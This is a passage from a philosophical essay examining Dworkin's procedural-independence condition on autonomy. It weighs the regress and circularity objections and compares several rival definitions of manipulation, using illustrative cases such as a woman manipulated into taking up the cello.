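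Hill's deferential wife is a difficult case for Benson's requirement too. She is proud of how well she serves, so it seems odd to say that she lacks a sense of worth. Benson could reply that she values herself as a servant but does not think her own opinion counts. That may be right, but deciding how much self-worth is enough is no easier than deciding whether someone's upbringing subverted her judgement.

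Critics worry more about what others might do with such verdicts. Serene Khader objects that substantive theories invalidate the choices of people who choose the "wrong" kind of life, and Walsh notes that Oshana accepts strong paternalistic intervention as sometimes necessary to preserve autonomy. A theorist can deny that the wife is autonomous and still think that interfering would do more harm than good, so the theory alone does not justify intervention in any given case. But that theorist can no longer cite respect for her autonomy, which is one of the main reasons for leaving adults alone.

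### Responding to good reasons

Knutzen prefers a different kind of indirect constraint, on which autonomous people must be able to recognise what really counts for and against their choices and act accordingly. The main argument is that autonomy brings responsibility. We think better or worse of autonomous people for how they run their lives, and we think they have a strong claim against paternalistic interference. Neither attitude makes much sense towards someone who cannot see what makes one choice better than another, whom Knutzen compares to a blindfolded person throwing darts. For example, parents can overrule a small child who wants sweets for dinner, even if she wholeheartedly approves of that wish.

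Knutzen also argues that theories like Dworkin's arbitrarily treat facts and values differently. If the subservient wife's parents had told her, falsely, that women cannot understand money, Dworkin would count this as deception. If they had instead raised her to feel that her own interests hardly matter compared with a husband's, this could distort her view of her life at least as badly, but it would not be a lie about a plain matter of fact.

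Responsiveness to reasons suggests the rule that Dworkin lacked. An influence subverts reflection if it makes a person less able to recognise and respond to good reasons, and improves reflection if it makes her more able to do so. The rule explains why Ruth's first therapist helped her. It also applies to customs and upbringings, since a custom can blind people to reasons even if nobody meant it to.

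The obvious worry is that the person no longer rules herself. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith accept something close to this. O'Shea's *Autonomy and Orthonomy* explains that they would replace the ideal of self-rule with "orthonomy", or right rule, because they see nothing special in someone's desires fitting her higher-order attitudes. A man may want to be moved by his desire to become a missionary, but this attitude could come from a whim, muddled thinking or the pressure of a religious community. Christman objects that if autonomy requires responding to objectively good reasons, all of us fail some of the time, and being autonomous becomes little more than thinking clearly. Dworkin had a similar fear and distanced himself from theories on which "all good things go together" and the autonomous person must also be virtuous and free of neurosis.

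O'Shea replies that even Christman requires some rationality, since he excludes people whose desires or beliefs are plainly inconsistent. O'Shea adds that recognising a reason is a way of being open to the world, unlike obeying another person. This reply is convincing up to a point. When Ruth notices that her wrist hurts and decides to practise less, she isn't obeying anyone. Knutzen also requires only that people have the capacity to choose well, so they remain free to live foolishly.

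The worry returns when other people have to judge whether someone has this capacity. The parents who taught their child to fear doubt would say that doubt blinds her to the most important reasons. We can partly answer them without settling whether God exists, because a child who feels too guilty to ask questions is poorly equipped to respond to whatever reasons there are, including any good reasons for believing. The rule is therefore fairly uncontroversial when applied to influences that stop people from inquiring, but far more controversial when people can inquire freely and reach conclusions that the judge considers blind.

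A test based only on Ruth's access to good reasons also fails to account for steering. It would have to treat her aunt's lie about the cellist grandmother the same as a mistake her aunt sincerely believed, even though only the lie put Ruth's conclusion under someone else's control.

### Taylor's threshold condition

James Stacey Taylor makes that control the centre of his theory. Dworkin (2009), in *Practical Autonomy and Bioethics*, a review of Taylor's book of that name, quotes the condition that a person's decision must meet to be autonomous. In slightly simpler words, its three clauses are:

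1. No other agent has affected the information on which she bases the decision in order to lead her to make a particular decision.
2. If another agent has done so, she is aware of the way in which the information was affected.
3. If another agent has done so and she is unaware of it, she does not make the decision that the agent intended.

Suppose the aunt told her story to get Ruth to take lessons, and Ruth believes it and signs up. Her decision is not autonomous, because the aunt affected her information for that purpose, Ruth does not know this, and she does what her aunt intended. If a cousin tells her about the lie beforehand and she signs up anyway, she meets the condition. She also meets it if the story puts her off and she takes up pottery. If the aunt was mistaken rather than lying, nobody was steering Ruth. These answers are much more definite than any Dworkin's wording gives, and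 reaching them does not require saying what good reasoning is.

Taylor's condition is about decisions and Dworkin's is about identification, but Taylor's clauses are easy to adapt. We can ask whether someone affected Ruth's information in order to make her approve of her desire. The more serious limitation is that the condition covers only influence through information. The hypnotist gave Ruth a wish and an approval, and the friend who wanted a duet partner trained her feelings through warmth and coldness. Neither needed to change what she knew. Taylor offers the condition as necessary for autonomy, not as a complete account, so he could add to it to cover these cases, but he would have to say which ways of changing feelings are objectionable.

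The clause about awareness is also less precise than it looks. Ruth knows that the advertisement by the lake exists to sell cellos. She may not know that the company tested forty versions and chose the one that worked best on lonely people. If she doesn't, it isn't clear whether she is aware of "the way" in which someone affected her information.

The subservient wife passes if the people around her taught her what they believed without aiming at any particular decision. Taylor might well accept this result. Dworkin reports that Taylor's conception is political, meaning that it concerns how other agents affect a person's decisions, and that Taylor's model of lost autonomy is a slave directed by a master or a soldier directed by an officer. On this view, an upbringing that nobody directs is a misfortune other than lost autonomy. But this answer is clear only because it leaves out the case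 that made Dworkin's condition seem unclear.

### In defence of a loose condition

Perhaps we should not expect a single verdict. Walsh assesses a choice at several points in time, including when the person first makes it, while she keeps to it, and in the future. At each point, Walsh considers whether the person is competent to appraise her own life and whether she can engage with perspectives other than her own. Walsh takes the second criterion from Andrea Westlund, who calls this ability dialogical reflection. The dialogue may be imaginary, and the person need not give up her view, but she must be able to see her choice as a choice.

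One of Walsh's examples is a student who chooses nursing after considering the alternatives. Her family had praised her for helping with a sick sibling, a school counsellor had steered her towards the profession, and most of the nurses she had met were probably women. On Walsh's account, her early years made the choice less autonomous, but she may have made it more autonomous since by coming to value the work in the light of other options. Walsh therefore does not conclude that the choice isn't her own. The same approach suits the subservient wife, who might have been unable to picture any other life at fifteen but able to at forty. It also applies to Agnes after her vow. Walsh discusses a nun in the same position, and thinks that her obedience remains autonomous only while she can still see that she might do otherwise.

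Walsh admits that the method is "messy" and that a person's assessment of her own past may be shaped by the upbringing she is assessing. The method is also less neutral than Walsh intends, because she denies that people are reflecting in the required way if they always fall back on religious dogma to explain their choices. That would exclude some devout people who fully understand the alternatives. Still, judging influences by degree is better than drawing a single line, because comparing two influences is often easier than classifying either one.

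Joel Anderson questions whether autonomy is the kind of property a formula could detect. In *Disputing Autonomy*, he argues that hierarchical theories, including Dworkin's, cannot properly account for how people claim autonomy, dispute it and settle the dispute, because they treat a practical and normative matter as a metaphysical one. On this approach, a loose standard might work somewhat like "reasonable care" in law. Nobody can define reasonable care in advance for every occasion, but people can bring a specific complaint and others can answer it. Ruth's sister might say that Ruth loves the cello only because of their aunt's story, and Ruth could show that she had signed up for lessons before she heard it. The weakness is that this depends on somebody raising the complaint, and nobody will in a village where everyone admires subservient wives.

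The best defence of Dworkin's theory is in his 2009 review of Taylor's. He argued that a defensible concept of autonomy must not only be clear, consistent and faithful to usage, but also define an ideal that bears on some set of problems, such as paternalism, obedience to authority or medical ethics. He thought that Taylor's careful analysis yielded very little on the bioethical questions it was meant to address. Taylor concludes, for instance, that informed consent does not rest on autonomy, and he opposes laws against organ markets because they restrict people's choices. Dworkin replied that laws against theft restrict choices too, and that the case for organ markets depends largely on their consequences and fairness. He also supported a market in kidneys, but based his support on a different idea, a person's right to decide what happens to her body.

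By this measure, Dworkin's condition does reasonably well on behaviour control, the problem he designed it for. A rough distinction is enough for a prison choosing between evening classes and electrical brain stimulation. A school can also use it to see that it should stop punishing pupils for asking questions, without first deciding whether its teaching as a whole subverts their judgement. The condition is much less suited to showing that a contented wife's approval of her own life is not really hers. That would require judging her whole upbringing, and the people judging it would need better grounds than their dislike of the result.

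## Is the condition circular, or does it restart the regress?

A loose standard can still be useful, but two other objections would make Dworkin's condition useless even in easy cases. Irving Thalberg argued that it requires an endless series of endorsements. The other objection is that the condition is circular, because it explains autonomy by the absence of manipulation, and manipulation is just influence that undermines autonomy. People often confuse the two objections because in both cases the explanation never seems to be complete. But answering one may not answer the other, since the regress is about which attitudes a person would need in order to be autonomous and the circularity is about what the words mean.

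### Thalberg's regress

Christman reports that Thalberg objected to procedural independence. In *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), Thalberg asked what we should make of someone whose attitude is the product of childhood conditioning.

1. A desire is autonomous only if the person identifies with it and her identification is procedurally independent.
2. An identification is procedurally independent only if it is itself autonomous.
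3. What holds for desires holds for identifications too, so an identification is autonomous only if the person independently identifies with it.
4. That further identification must also be autonomous, so it needs another above it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody has an endless series of identifications, so nobody has an autonomous desire.

Ruth wants to play the cello and is glad that she wants to. Perhaps she is also pleased to be someone who welcomes such wishes instead of sneering at them. It is hard to say what her attitude would be one level further up, but the argument requires infinitely many levels.

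Frankfurt's theory faces the same threat of regress, which Gary Watson had pressed in 1975. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Regress or Incompleteness Problem because the series of endorsements need not be endless. Ruth's gladness might be autonomous for some reason other than a further endorsement, but then the hierarchy of attitudes does not fully explain autonomy. Admitting this would be awkward for Frankfurt, but Dworkin had already done so by adding a second condition.

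### Frankfurt's way of ending the series

Simply stopping the series leads to what Christman calls the *ab initio* problem (Latin for "from the beginning"). If the series stops at an attitude that Ruth does not endorse, her autonomy seems to rest on something that is not autonomous. Christman is certain that a person cannot autonomously want something if manipulation further up the hierarchy produced her endorsement.

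He is right about manipulation, but an attitude can also be "not autonomous" simply because the person has never endorsed it. Ruth has never asked herself whether she approves of disliking pain, yet it would be odd to conclude that every decision based on this dislike is alien to her. The series can therefore stop at an unendorsed attitude without harm, as long as nobody planted it.

Frankfurt held in 1971 that the series of higher-order desires has "no theoretical limit" but that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire can end it. Watson replied that ending it there is arbitrary unless the person has a reason to. Frankfurt's 1987 account of decisiveness was meant to supply that reason. On this account, the person stops because she expects further inquiry to change nothing. Ruth the accountant, who checks a column of figures twice and then stops, may have made the same mistake both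 times, but any piece of thinking carries that risk, and her stopping is hardly arbitrary. Frankfurt added that a person's commitment overcomes a division within her and then guides her other preferences and decisions.

*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes a weaker version, in which the person need only be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher level. This ends the regress because the absence of an aversion is not another attitude that needs endorsement.

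Both versions explain how reflection can end, but neither rules out manipulation. Suppose Ruth's hypnotist, like Christman's, also ordered her to keep her endorsement, and on Wednesday he confesses and shows her his notes. Ruth believes him, thinks it over for an hour, and finds she is still delighted to want to play. She has no reservations and no higher-order aversion, and she believes that no further inquiry would change her mind. The hypnotist has made that belief true, so requiring it to be correct would not help Frankfurt.

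Christman wonders whether Frankfurt might mean that the identification must be objectively reasonable. That would exclude an implanted wish to eat gravel. But a sensible hypnotist would implant a reasonable wish, such as a wish to take up the cello, and this requirement would not exclude it.

Requiring decisiveness also excludes people who should qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter, who thinks ambivalence is often inescapable, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. Such a person may never commit herself without reservation, but her attitudes can still be more her own than Ruth's undivided attitude is.

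### Why a condition on causes is different

Dworkin's condition concerns what produced Ruth's attitude, and it does not require her to have another one. A will is valid only if nobody forced or tricked the person who signed it, but she needn't sign a second will approving of the first. Similarly, Ruth's gladness can be independent because no hypnotist or lying aunt produced it, even if she has never thought about her gladness. Thalberg's argument requires that an independent identification be autonomous in the full sense, and Dworkin can deny this. *Disputing Autonomy* accordingly classes his theory and Frankfurt's as different responses to the regress.

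The regress returns if an influence counts as "alien", in Dworkin's word, only when the person herself would disown it, because a hypnotist could have arranged her verdict too. This is a problem for historical theories that rely on what she would accept. Dworkin's examples avoid it, since whether someone lied to Ruth doesn't depend on whether she minds.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) presents a different series. We can ask how a person arrived at any endorsement, then whether her grounds for it were authentically hers, and so on, and manipulation could have entered at any step. If we treat this as a series of causes, it need not be endless, since Ruth's goes back only to her infancy.

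Tracing a person's values back far enough will nearly always turn up a manipulation, because adults have lied to nearly every child about something that shaped her values. If one manipulation anywhere in a person's past disqualified every later approval, nobody's approval would be independent. It is better to ask whether the manipulation still controls the approval. If Ruth learns that her grandmother never touched a cello, thinks again, and finds other reasons to be glad of her wish, the lie remains part of the history of her enthusiasm but no longer controls whether she approves of it.

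So Dworkin escapes Thalberg's regress, provided he can say which causes disqualify an approval.

### The circle

The circularity objection is that he cannot do this without using the idea he set out to explain.

1. An approval is autonomous only if it arose without manipulation or similar interference.
2. Nobody can apply this test without knowing what counts as manipulation or similar interference.
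3. What makes an influence count is that it undermines autonomy.
4. To find out whether an approval is autonomous, we must therefore already know which influences undermine autonomy, which is what the test was supposed to tell us.

Dworkin's wording makes the third premise easy to accept, because "alien" and "subvert" come close to meaning a loss of self-government. Patricia Greenspan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), mentions autonomy explicitly. She describes coercion and deception as the usual categories of "intentional interference with another agent's autonomy", and thinks manipulation belongs partly to each.

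The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy raises a related doubt, suggesting that independence has "no fixed meaning" until we know what kinds of it self-rule requires. Ruth depends on her teacher to correct her bowing and on Bach for the music she plays. Neither threatens her self-rule, but we can say so only because we already have some idea of what self-rule involves. The entry therefore puts the ability to rule oneself at the core of autonomy and suggests that a full account of that ability will include freedom from manipulation. Independence would then follow from a theory of self-rule, and we could not use it to construct that theory.

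This is a fair point about independence in general, but Dworkin also named particular influences, and the third premise is false of some of them. We don't need a theory of autonomy to find out whether a hypnotist called on Monday, or to tell whether Ruth's aunt lied by comparing what she said with what she believed. The condition may still be circular for "manipulation" and for the "and so on" that ends Dworkin's list, and most of the hard cases fall under those two headings.

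### Can a manipulated person be autonomous?

If manipulation sometimes leaves autonomy intact, then "manipulation" cannot mean "influence that undermines autonomy", and the condition is not circular in this way. Klenk and Hancock argue that manipulation can leave autonomy intact, against Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who hold that online manipulation is covert influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making and violates their autonomy. Klenk and Hancock object to treating the link between manipulation and lost autonomy as a matter of definition, like the link between being a bachelor and being unmarried. Whether manipulation undermines autonomy has to be investigated, just as we have to look at a bottle to see whether it is plastic.

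Klenk and Hancock's main example is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. It reminds people of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts them to reconsider, partly based on what its algorithm rates as good reasons. One devoted user drops several old friends, whose company now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She endorses all this and responds well to reasons, so she counts as autonomous under two influential theories of autonomy. Klenk and Hancock still think the app manipulates her, because its influence seems overpowering and illegitimate.

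The example is unconvincing as it stands because, as far as we are told, the app openly does what she wanted. The troubling part is how much of her life she has handed over to it, which is a loss of substantive independence, like Agnes's when she took her vow. If the algorithm had instead steered her away from her friends because lonely people renew their subscriptions, she would clearly have been manipulated, but it would no longer be clear that her approval of her new life was her own.

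The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better example. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, which seems to support her autonomy. A defender of the third premise could reply that Irving briefly undermines her autonomy to protect it in the long run. Dworkin doesn't need to settle this, because his condition excludes only approval produced by manipulation. Tonya approved of leaving before Irving did anything, and his tactic targeted her temptation to return.

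Sarah Buss's challenge goes further, because it covers that kind of approval too. She argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Manipulators usually rely on their victims to choose rather than taking the choice away. In Martin and Strudler's account of the argument in *Much Ado About Truth* (2012), a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in the circumstances, and deception does not prevent this. By this test, Cordelia chooses autonomously in Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, which Buss discusses, even though Johannes deceives her about his love and his intentions until she falls for him, and then abandons her.

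If Buss is right, Dworkin's condition avoids circularity but fails anyway, because there would be no reason to make autonomy depend on the absence of manipulation.

Buss also argues that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign and romance may even require some. This is true, but it mainly concerns when manipulation is wrong. Martin and Strudler imagine someone who uses a made-up story to lure a friend to the airport, where he will find his wife, home from military service in Iraq. Nobody has wronged the husband, even though he acted on a false premise that someone else chose. An influence can therefore count as this kind of control under Dworkin's condition without being wrong.

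Her main argument uses too weak a test of autonomy, because Ruth also makes the choice she sees as justified when she signs up for lessons after the hypnotist's visit. Martin and Strudler reply that the basis for this sense of justification matters. They propose that the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus knew he might not reach India, so his mistake did not make his decision to sail less autonomous.

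That principle seems too broad, because an honest mistake by Ruth's aunt would then reduce Ruth's autonomy as much as a lie would. Martin and Strudler explain the difference with a further argument about trust. Cordelia trusted Johannes, so she let him decide for her what was true about him, and he used that position against her. This fits Dworkin's view that someone else is responsible for a deceived person's conclusions, and it gives Dworkin a reason for excluding deception that does not apply to honest mistakes.

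### When a circle is informative

Even if the condition is circular, the circularity may do little harm. A poison is a substance that damages health, and being healthy partly consists in not being poisoned. Nobody could learn both words from these definitions alone. But chemists can identify arsenic and doctors can recognise a failing liver, and what each group knows helps the other. Similarly, we can recognise lies and hypnosis without a theory of autonomy, and we can recognise people who are plainly in charge of their own minds, such as Joan arguing with herself about the cost of a cello. We can then use each kind of judgement to correct the other. Dworkin's condition can therefore guide judgement even if it doesn't define autonomy in wholly different terms.

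This reply works only where we have a starting point. Two people who disagree about whether the subservient wife's upbringing left her autonomous will probably disagree in the same way about whether it manipulated her, and neither judgment is independent evidence for the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of moral definitions suggests how Dworkin could avoid circularity. If murder is defined as wrongful homicide, we can't find out whether a killing was wrong by asking whether it was murder. But manipulation could be defined in terms of something like deception, which we can detect separately and have separate reasons to dislike. A definition of this kind would remove the circularity if it covered every case Dworkin wanted to exclude, though it is disputed whether any does.

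### Beginning with attitudes nobody chose

Even a good definition of manipulation would not solve the general *ab initio* problem. If people's initial attitudes had to be autonomous before anything built on them could be, nobody would satisfy Dworkin's condition.

Robert Noggle's *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) starts by comparing personal autonomy to political self-rule. A person can lose control to an outside force, as a state does when it is conquered, or to an inner one such as an addiction, as a state does to a usurper. The comparison also suggests an answer to the problem. A new country's first government cannot have taken office under laws the country had already made, but it doesn't follow that no government is legitimate.

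Noggle reaches a similar conclusion about selves. According to Abdullayeva's *Educating for Autonomy* (2020), he denies that an attitude must derive from another authentic attitude to be authentic, or truly the person's own. If it had to, the first attitudes would have to make themselves authentic, which "requires a self-creating self that could never exist". Such a self would have to exist before it was created.

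Noggle thinks that a self emerges gradually from what he calls a psychological "soup". A child acquires a fairly stable set of core beliefs and preferences, and the ability to reflect on and revise them. Later changes are authentic if they come from within, typically because the person resolves a conflict among things she already believes or values. For example, a believer may lose her faith because she cannot reconcile it with the suffering she sees.

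Abdullayeva's other example is John Stuart Mill, whose father and Jeremy Bentham gave him a strictly rationalistic education. Mill came to feel that his habit of rational reflection was alien to him and fell into a depression. He later recommitted to utilitarianism based on his own experience. If a surgeon had installed the same conviction in his brain, it would not have been authentic, because it would not have grown out of what was there before.

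This helps explain why the hypnotist is the wrong kind of cause and Joan's parents are not. Joan's parents helped form the only self she has ever had, whereas the hypnotist overrode an existing self that had no interest in music. We can draw this distinction without using the word "autonomy".

The drawback is that a first self counts as authentic however it was formed, which Noggle accepts. He describes Edgar, a crime boss's son whose father encouraged his cruelty, and Olivia, whose upbringing taught her that women are naturally subservient and whose deepest wish is to be a housewife. Noggle denies that a better Olivia is imprisoned inside the one we meet, though we may be outraged at what happened to her and to Edgar.

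Abdullayeva objects that Olivia's parents may have given her a desire to submit that she cannot resist or reason her way out of, and that a life she could not have refused is not autonomous. Abdullayeva would call a person's first attitudes neither authentic nor inauthentic until the person is able to take a stand on them. She is right that Olivia's life is not autonomous, if Olivia really has no power to resist. But Noggle could answer that Olivia's attitudes are her own and that she lacks the ability to revise them. That seems the more natural description. It also allows an upbringing to fail Dworkin's condition because it damaged a child's powers of reflection, without the further claim that it replaced her real self.

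New values raise a further difficulty. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a paradox from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value is continuous with her old ones, she is only working out what they already implied. If it isn't, the change is not her doing. Noggle's account fits continuous changes much better than discontinuous ones. Callard's solution is that a person's present efforts can depend on the value she is trying to acquire. Joan, for example, may have sat through her first concerts half bored, trying to hear what other people heard. She would then have come to love music through her own efforts, even though her earlier values didn't imply it.

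A patient manipulator is harder for Noggle to exclude than a hypnotist. Suppose a cello dealer notices that Ruth regrets having done so little outside the office. For a year he mentions people who took up an instrument at fifty and never mentions those who gave up. Ruth resolves the conflict between her regret and her routine by buying a cello. The change grew out of things she already cared about, so it seems to pass Noggle's test, but the dealer chose which conflict she would dwell on and how she would resolve it. To decide whether he manipulated her or merely encouraged her, we need an account of manipulation, which Noggle's theory of the self does not provide.

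## Can manipulation be defined without appeal to autonomy?

The cello dealer told Ruth nothing false and never pressed her to buy, but he steered her with true stories about people who had taken up an instrument late in life. Whether he manipulated her depends on how we define manipulation, and Dworkin can use a definition only if we can apply it without first deciding whether Ruth is autonomous. A definition that meets this requirement may still give the wrong result in clear cases. It may also cover only influence on choices, which would make it less useful to Dworkin because his condition is about what people approve of.

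The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation describes a case in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and he has failed to persuade her with reasons. The article lists ten tactics he might try next, such as charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan, making her feel guilty, nagging her, making her doubt her own judgement, and threatening to sulk. People call all of these manipulative, so a definition should cover most of them without also covering ordinary persuasion.

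### Bypassing reason

Manipulation could be defined, on the model of hypnosis, as influence that bypasses reason. Such influence changes what a person does or wants without any input from her deliberation. We can apply this definition without a theory of autonomy, because whether Ruth deliberated is a question about her psychology. It also applies to approval as easily as to action, since the hypnotist bypassed her reason when he implanted her gladness, just as he did when he implanted the wish. But it excludes all ten of Irving's tactics. If he makes Tonya feel guilty, she takes the guilt into account when she deliberates, and may weigh it carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people wildly exaggerate the power of hypnosis and subliminal advertising, so this definition might cover very few real cases.

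A looser definition says that manipulation is any influence that brings something non-rational into deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", which usefully includes preferences and goals as well as decisions. The looser definition covers guilt trips, but it also seems to cover a frightening picture of a smoker's lungs, an appeal to the Golden Rule, and a clean shirt at a job interview. We could exclude these by allowing that some appeals to emotion are rational, but we would then have to say which ones, and that is nearly the question we started with.

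Massimo Renzo's recent proposal is more promising. He thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she falls short, perhaps by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view the manipulator exploits the person's reasoning instead of bypassing it, which fits Irving's tactics much better.

Whether Renzo's definition of manipulation is circular depends on which account of autonomy it is combined with. Knutzen explains autonomy as the capacity to recognise and respond to good reasons, so on that account the definition would make manipulation an interference with something very close to autonomy. Dworkin explains autonomy by identification and its causes, so he could use the definition without circularity.

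He would have to extend it, though, from reasons for acting to reasons for approving. He would also have to say which reasons count, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about all such accounts. If Ruth's reasons are whatever serves the goals she already has, someone who gives her new goals might not interfere with her response to any of those reasons. If her reasons are objective, we have to know whether the cello is a good use of her evenings before we can say whether anyone manipulated her into approving of it. Dworkin wanted to avoid judging whether a person's pursuits are worthwhile.

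### Hidden influence

Many of Irving's tactics work best if Tonya doesn't notice them. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines manipulating someone as imposing a hidden influence on her decision-making, through her beliefs, desires, emotions or habits. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it, or if it keeps her from becoming aware of it by undermining assumptions she can usually rely on.

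Two examples about martinis show how the definition works. In the first, a woman loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and her friends parade the finest ones in front of her. She knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so if she drinks, the decision is hers. In the second, different friends know she worries about her weight and share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and decides not to drink, which she thinks is the better choice. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated her, because she was unaware of their influence. In their view, this is manipulation even if she reasoned well and the articles were true.

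One can apply this definition without taking a view about autonomy, but the argument for it depends on such a view. Susser and colleagues also describe manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power", and they reject rival definitions for missing how manipulation deprives people of authorship over their decisions. Authorship in this sense is hard to distinguish from autonomy. Dworkin could adopt the definition without the argument, but he would then have to judge it by how well it classifies cases.

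The definition of manipulation as hidden influence has trouble with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard *not* to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knows she is being guilt-tripped either cannot resist, and so is coerced, or can resist but doesn't, and so is moved by bad reasons. This seems to relabel the problem. Coercion, as they describe it, removes a person's acceptable alternatives, and a guilt trip does not. If Ruth's mother sighs until Ruth cancels her lesson, "coerced" is too strong, and "moved by bad reasons" omits that her mother supplied those reasons on purpose.

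The reply is even weaker when the influence is on approval. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can make it part of their own deliberation. This is often true of decisions, but feelings respond less well to information. Suppose Ruth realises how the friend who wanted a duet partner has trained her feelings. A month later, she may still feel ashamed in the weeks when she doesn't want to play. If the friend carries on openly, the definition no longer counts the influence as manipulation, even though the shame by which Ruth judges herself still comes from the friend's training.

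Deciding whether an influence is hidden also takes some care. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can easily guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead. By this standard, whether the dealer's influence was hidden depends on what Ruth could reasonably assume about him. She could expect him to talk up late beginners if she thought of him as a salesman, but not if he had let her think of him as a friend who happened to sell cellos.

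### Trickery

Noggle's theory of the self didn't settle whether the dealer manipulated Ruth, but he had defined manipulation in an earlier paper (1996). He starts from the idea that norms govern our mental states. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters for the choice at hand. To manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms. The model manipulator is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a murderous jealousy.

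This definition applies to approval more directly than the others because it mentions emotions and desires. Ruth's aunt gave her a false belief about her grandmother, and Ruth's pride was based on it. The friend made her ashamed of something that was not shameful. In each case we can point to a faulty mental state behind the approval without asking whether Ruth was autonomous.

The hypnotist's influence is harder to classify as trickery. Wanting to play the cello is not a fault, and gladness seems a suitable response to having that desire. To find a fault in Ruth's implanted gladness, we need a norm for approval itself. One possible norm is that people should approve only of desires that fit their own values, but we need the theory of autonomy to determine which values are Ruth's own. Another is that people should approve only of desires worth having. That norm gives up Dworkin's neutrality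 and still finds no fault in Ruth's approval, since playing the cello is worth wanting. Defining manipulation as trickery therefore works when the approval rests on some other faulty state, but fails when the manipulator produces the approval directly.

Supporters of the definition also disagree about whose norms count. Noggle and Claudia Mills go by what the influencer believes, so Iago manipulates Othello because he knows Othello's suspicions are unfounded. Jason Hanna prefers norms that are objectively correct. For example, suppose parents make their child feel guilty about religious doubt because they sincerely believe guilt is the right response. They are not manipulating the child on Noggle's version. They may be on Hanna's, but we can't tell without knowing whether guilt is the right response.

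Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives counterexamples in which the target seems to violate no norm. In one, a husband who is a terrible cook tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. She believes him, and her fear may be entirely reasonable. In another, a politician who doesn't care about the environment notices that voters do, and wins office by giving them good arguments for protecting it. The voters accept sound arguments for a true conclusion, as they should.

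A defender of the trickery account could say that the voters violated a norm against acting on insincere influences. Klenk objects that manipulation would then be, roughly, the attempt to make people violate a norm against being manipulated. This is a second way a definition of manipulation can become circular, and it doesn't involve autonomy.

### Pressure, and mistakes

The cook's threat suggests that some manipulation is simply pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but agrees because he feels intimidated. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that it is overwhelmingly difficult to resist.

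This account doesn't appeal to autonomy, since we can describe what the patient would lose by refusing and how hard refusing would be. But it doesn't cover Iago, who drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello and puts no pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept that there are other kinds of manipulation, so for them this limits the account more than it refutes it. The limit that matters for Dworkin is instead that pressure changes what people approve of only when it lasts, as it did when Ruth's husband's threats gradually turned her against music.

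The obvious repair is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something like this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a definition doesn't explain what the two have in common. This is less of a problem for Dworkin than for most, because he was writing a list. But his list ends with "and so on", and we can extend it to new cases only if we know why its members are on it.

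In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to supply what is missing. On his "Mistake Account", manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own judgement about what is best. For example, someone may give in to nagging while thinking that she shouldn't.

Nagging fits this description well. The case of the cook's wife does not, because she may think it best to eat a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim that manipulative pressure works through akrasia is convincing. The account also covers only choices. Approval can't be akratic in this sense, since it is one of the judgements that an akratic choice goes against. So when pressure changes what a person approves of, the Mistake Account has to treat the result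 as a faulty attitude, and the difficulty about norms for approval returns.

### Careless influence

Klenk thinks all these definitions focus on what the manipulator is trying to do to his target, when they should focus on what he doesn't care about. The manipulator wants a result and picks whatever method will produce it. He doesn't care whether the method helps his target see her reasons, except as a means to that result.

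A persuader avoids manipulation only if his choice of method meets two conditions. The method must reveal to the other person her reasons for doing what he wants, and he would have chosen a different one if it had not. A method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. A display of emotion can do this without any argument.

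The politician violates the first condition, since she would have dropped the good arguments if slogans had worked better. So does the dealer, who would have told stories about people who gave up if those had sold more cellos. Manipulators need not deceive anyone, or even be aware of what they are doing. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Klenk's account can count this as manipulation, unlike definitions that require an intention to mislead.

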